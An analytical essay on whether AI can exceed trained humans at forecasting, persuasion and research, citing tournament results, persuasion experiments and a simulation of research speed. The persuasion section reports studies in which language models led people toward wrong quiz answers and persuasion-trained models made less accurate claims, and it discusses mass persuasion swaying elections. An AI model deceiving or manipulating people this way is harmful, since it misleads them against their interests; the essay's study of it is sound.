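Arvind Narayanan used this example in a keynote speech in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that no superintelligence will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, and that a surprising number of tasks are like that, with people "pretty much already at those limits". He is right about the weather, but the claim about other tasks needs evidence for each one, because chaos rules out only some predictions about a system. We can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but we can predict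 that July will be warmer than January. Better planning might also help a lot even where forecasts can't improve. For example, a town that can't predict floods can still build on higher ground.

### Whether AI can out-forecast trained people

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named two tasks in which they think irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit. They predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest. They admitted it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration or limited patience.

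Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) he wrote that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He treats it as a test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, there may be something special about the human level. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

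AI was well behind when they made the prediction. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), gives the bots' score relative to the professionals', with zero meaning a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
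|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots almost caught up with the professionals in about a year. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. By the summer round, the remaining gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four individual professionals still beat every bot.

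ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a similar history. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the half of the questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions often need judgement about a one-off event. The other half come from data such as share prices, and those may be easier for AI because it can look up many past figures.

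The human data in that comparison are weak. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not competed since, so newer models are compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and has planned a new round of human forecasts.

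The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that every forecaster on ForecastBench, human or machine, could see the market's price for each market question. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of 36%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. When the institute's own baseline models couldn't see the price, they did hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

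The two entries that came closest to beating the market were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions that had been settled, the superforecasters scored 0.083, apparently better than the market's 0.100. But a test of this size can hardly separate a superforecaster from a slightly better machine. If the true difference between two forecasters is 0.01, as in the example of 0.3 and 0.4, the standard error of the measured difference over 57 questions is about 0.012.

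Machines also started to win open contests. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot came third. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, but bots took first, second and fifth place there on 5 September. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. However, luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and the people who enter may not be the world's best.

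The results so far are consistent with the first prediction. AI has matched trained people, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not rule out, but it has not clearly passed them. Two close seasons are too few to show whether the bots have reached a limit or will keep improving beyond the human level. If Alexander's trendline holds, they will be well ahead by the summer of 2027.

The prediction also depends heavily on what "meaningfully" means. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), prices in the busiest prediction markets already match how often things happen, so even a very good forecaster can expect to beat them by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. If that is the largest gain possible, machines could be the best forecasters in the world and still score only slightly better than the next best.

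Forecasting bots seem to have some room for improvement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that bots still fail to open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or are too confident. Correcting these mistakes ought to improve their scores. The same essay credits the bots' success mainly to diligence. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and in half an hour it can do research that would take a person a week.

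The best forecasters also have blind spots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that earlier that year top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. That miss alone could be bad luck, but these forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and some AI specialists did better, so at least some of the error was reducible. The same post lists questions on which nobody has shown AI to be as good as the best people, such as how one event would change the chance of another, or what will happen decades from now. These questions may matter more for policy than the ones in tournaments.

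### Persuading people against their own interest

Persuasion is limited in a different way, because the other person can refuse. Even the best possible argument for some requests, such as giving your savings to a stranger, may be a bad one.

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people lose nothing by changing their minds. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to about 50% more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. In both experiments, people only had to report an opinion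 on a political or social question, and it is much easier to change a survey answer than to act against your own interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection to earlier tests by Google DeepMind. In some, a model only had to get people to believe a claim. In another, it had to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity. That is a real but small cost, and people often give to charity without any persuasion.

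Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz in which correct answers could earn them money, while a persuader chatted with them and pushed either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it about 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a person, so they earned less with Claude.

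This counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, and the model was an early one. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants in an online study, and the prediction is about trained people. A professional fraudster might have done better than both the participants and the model. The quiz takers also wanted the money and were wrong about which answer would earn it, so they didn't knowingly act against their interest. Deceiving someone about a fact they can't check is easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them, although most real frauds also depend on deception.

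None of these experiments tests the second prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. That would require comparing AI with experienced salespeople or con artists at persuading people who have enough at stake to be on their guard. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve such an experiment.

### What one more increment of intelligence buys

Scientists may have to wait years for an experiment, while forecasters and persuaders find out fairly soon whether they have succeeded. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that economists should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more progress additional intelligence brings when other inputs stay the same. According to The Korea Times column, he made much the same point as Kelly, that particle physicists need data from accelerators. Amodei still predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years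 of progress in biology into five to ten.

The column's own evidence, the small share of the Manhattan Project's budget that went to Los Alamos, is a poor guide to marginal returns. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos discovered that their simple design for a plutonium bomb would not work, because the plutonium from the reactors would start reacting too early. They switched to a much harder design that squeezed the plutonium from all sides. The bomb needed both this design and the plant that made the plutonium. When two inputs are both necessary, each one's share of the budget is weak evidence of what more of it would be worth.

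Medicine is a stronger case for the column, because the slow step takes years as well as money. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan said in Seoul. A better mind could choose better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter trials turns out to work, so perfect choices would yield about ten times as many medicines from the same number of trials. But doctors would still have to wait years for the first one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies should not allow rapid growth in experiments on people or institutions, whatever an AI might learn from them.

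### A model in which intelligence only saves wasted trials

In November 2026, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer put this argument into a simulation. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines an agent that faces a pool of hypotheses, most of them useless, and tests them one at a time. Some can be tested only after others have been confirmed. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the pool is useful, the chance that the next test pays off is

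β + (1 − β)*r*.

The ratio of these chances is how many times faster a clever agent makes progress than an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary agent has β = 0.1 and the clever one has β = 0.9. The ratio is 0.95/0.55, or 1.7, if half the hypotheses are useful, and 6.2 if 5% are. As useful hypotheses become very rare, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, which it can never exceed in a fixed pool.

The table gives the average times from Luuk's simulation of research in the physical world, assuming each test takes a month. In the last column, ten of the most important steps take five months each because somebody has to authorise them.

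| Agent | Without approval delays | With approval delays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (β = 0.1) | 7 years 4 months | 8 years 5 months |
| Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | 10 months | 18 months |
| Perfect (β = 1) | 9 months | 17 months |

Luuk concludes that intelligence can eliminate wasted tests but not necessary ones. The perfect agent still needs nine months, hardly less than the agent with β = 0.9. Luuk accepts that the process would be much faster if a computer could run each test in a second instead of a month.

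This is a useful way to think about the problem, but even at face value it allows for large gains beyond what people can do. A ninefold speed-up is close to the tenfold one in Amodei's forecast for biology. The two numbers come from unrelated guesses, but someone could accept Luuk's whole argument and still expect a century of biology in little more than a decade.

The limit of nine also follows from the values Luuk chose for β, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. The ordinary agent has a 10% chance of going straight to the best hypothesis, however many there are. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and no chemist has a 10% chance of picking the best of those. If people's chances fall as problems get harder and a better mind's chances fall more slowly, the ratio between them grows. In Luuk's own simulation, the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast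 as one that chose almost at random.

A bigger omission is that the agents, unlike real scientists, don't learn from one test which other hypotheses are worth testing. When a drug fails because it damages the liver, for example, chemists become wary of similar molecules. A better learner would draw more of these lessons from each result, so its lead could grow as the work went on, but in the model β never changes.

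The gain from more informative experiments can grow with the size of the problem, though Luuk argues that it is only a constant factor. Suppose that one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A technician who mixes drops from half the samples, tests the mixture, and keeps halving the infected group needs only ten. With a million samples, the numbers are about 500,000 and 20, so the better method cuts the number of tests by a factor of 50 in the first case and 25,000 in the second. Luuk also argues that the perfect agent already wastes no tests, but it avoids waste because it somehow knows the answer in advance, which the technician doesn't.

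Testing one hypothesis can also reduce the number of tests needed for others. A well-tested theory can settle many questions at once, so astronomers don't have to check the law of gravity again for each new comet. The model leaves this out, because every discovery in it needs its own test.

Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest assumption and concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster. The Korea Times column gives an example, though it uses the story to make a different point. The Wright brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which turned a slow and dangerous test into a quick and cheap one. Their better-funded rival, Samuel Langley, built a full-size aircraft from models that didn't scale up, and it fell into the Potomac River. AlphaFold did for protein shapes something similar to what the wind tunnel did for wings.

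Researchers still have to check that a quick test agrees with the slow one before relying on it. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over twenty years, they can look for an early sign in the blood, but they first need long studies to show that the sign is reliable. In medicine, much of the delay may therefore remain for the first generation of discoveries and shrink for later ones.

### When small advantages add up

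Even where only a small advantage is possible, it may be worth a great deal to someone who can use it many times. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 40% chance and the true chance is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 lower than the market's. But a bet that the event won't happen costs 60 cents and pays a dollar 70% of the time, for an average profit of 10 cents per bet.

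A bettor's money grows fastest in the long run if they stake a quarter of it on each such bet, and it then typically grows by about 2.2% per bet. After 100 bets, the bettor would typically have nearly nine times the original sum, and after 500, about 50,000 times.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Multiplying the money by about 55,000 would take roughly 500 bets of the kind described. The real bets must have varied a lot, and a result this extreme, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, surely also needed luck. Still, it shows that a forecaster can make a lot of money from a market without being far better than it.

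The growth didn't continue. Alexander asked the founder whether another seven months would turn the winnings into $200 billion. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Advantages in a market shrink as others copy them, and in chess they shrink because the strongest programs mostly draw. A small advantage therefore adds up best for whoever gets it first, and only while there are slower opponents.

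Small gains in persuasion can add up without any betting. A message that wins over one extra person in a hundred hardly matters in a single conversation, but it could decide a close election if a campaign had the same conversation with millions of voters. Hackenburg's experiment suggests that language models can hold such conversations on almost any political issue.

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, but Alexander got one from an AI in five minutes for $8. At that price, an organisation that could afford one good forecast a year can now buy a thousand for less money, even if none is better than the one it used to buy.

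A small improvement in forecasting doesn't help much with decisions that come only once. A government that is considering a war can't make the choice 500 times and get the average result. Suppose it would attack only if the chance of success was above 70%. A better adviser who corrects the estimate from 60% to 65% doesn't change the decision, but one who corrects it from 75% to 65% may prevent the war.
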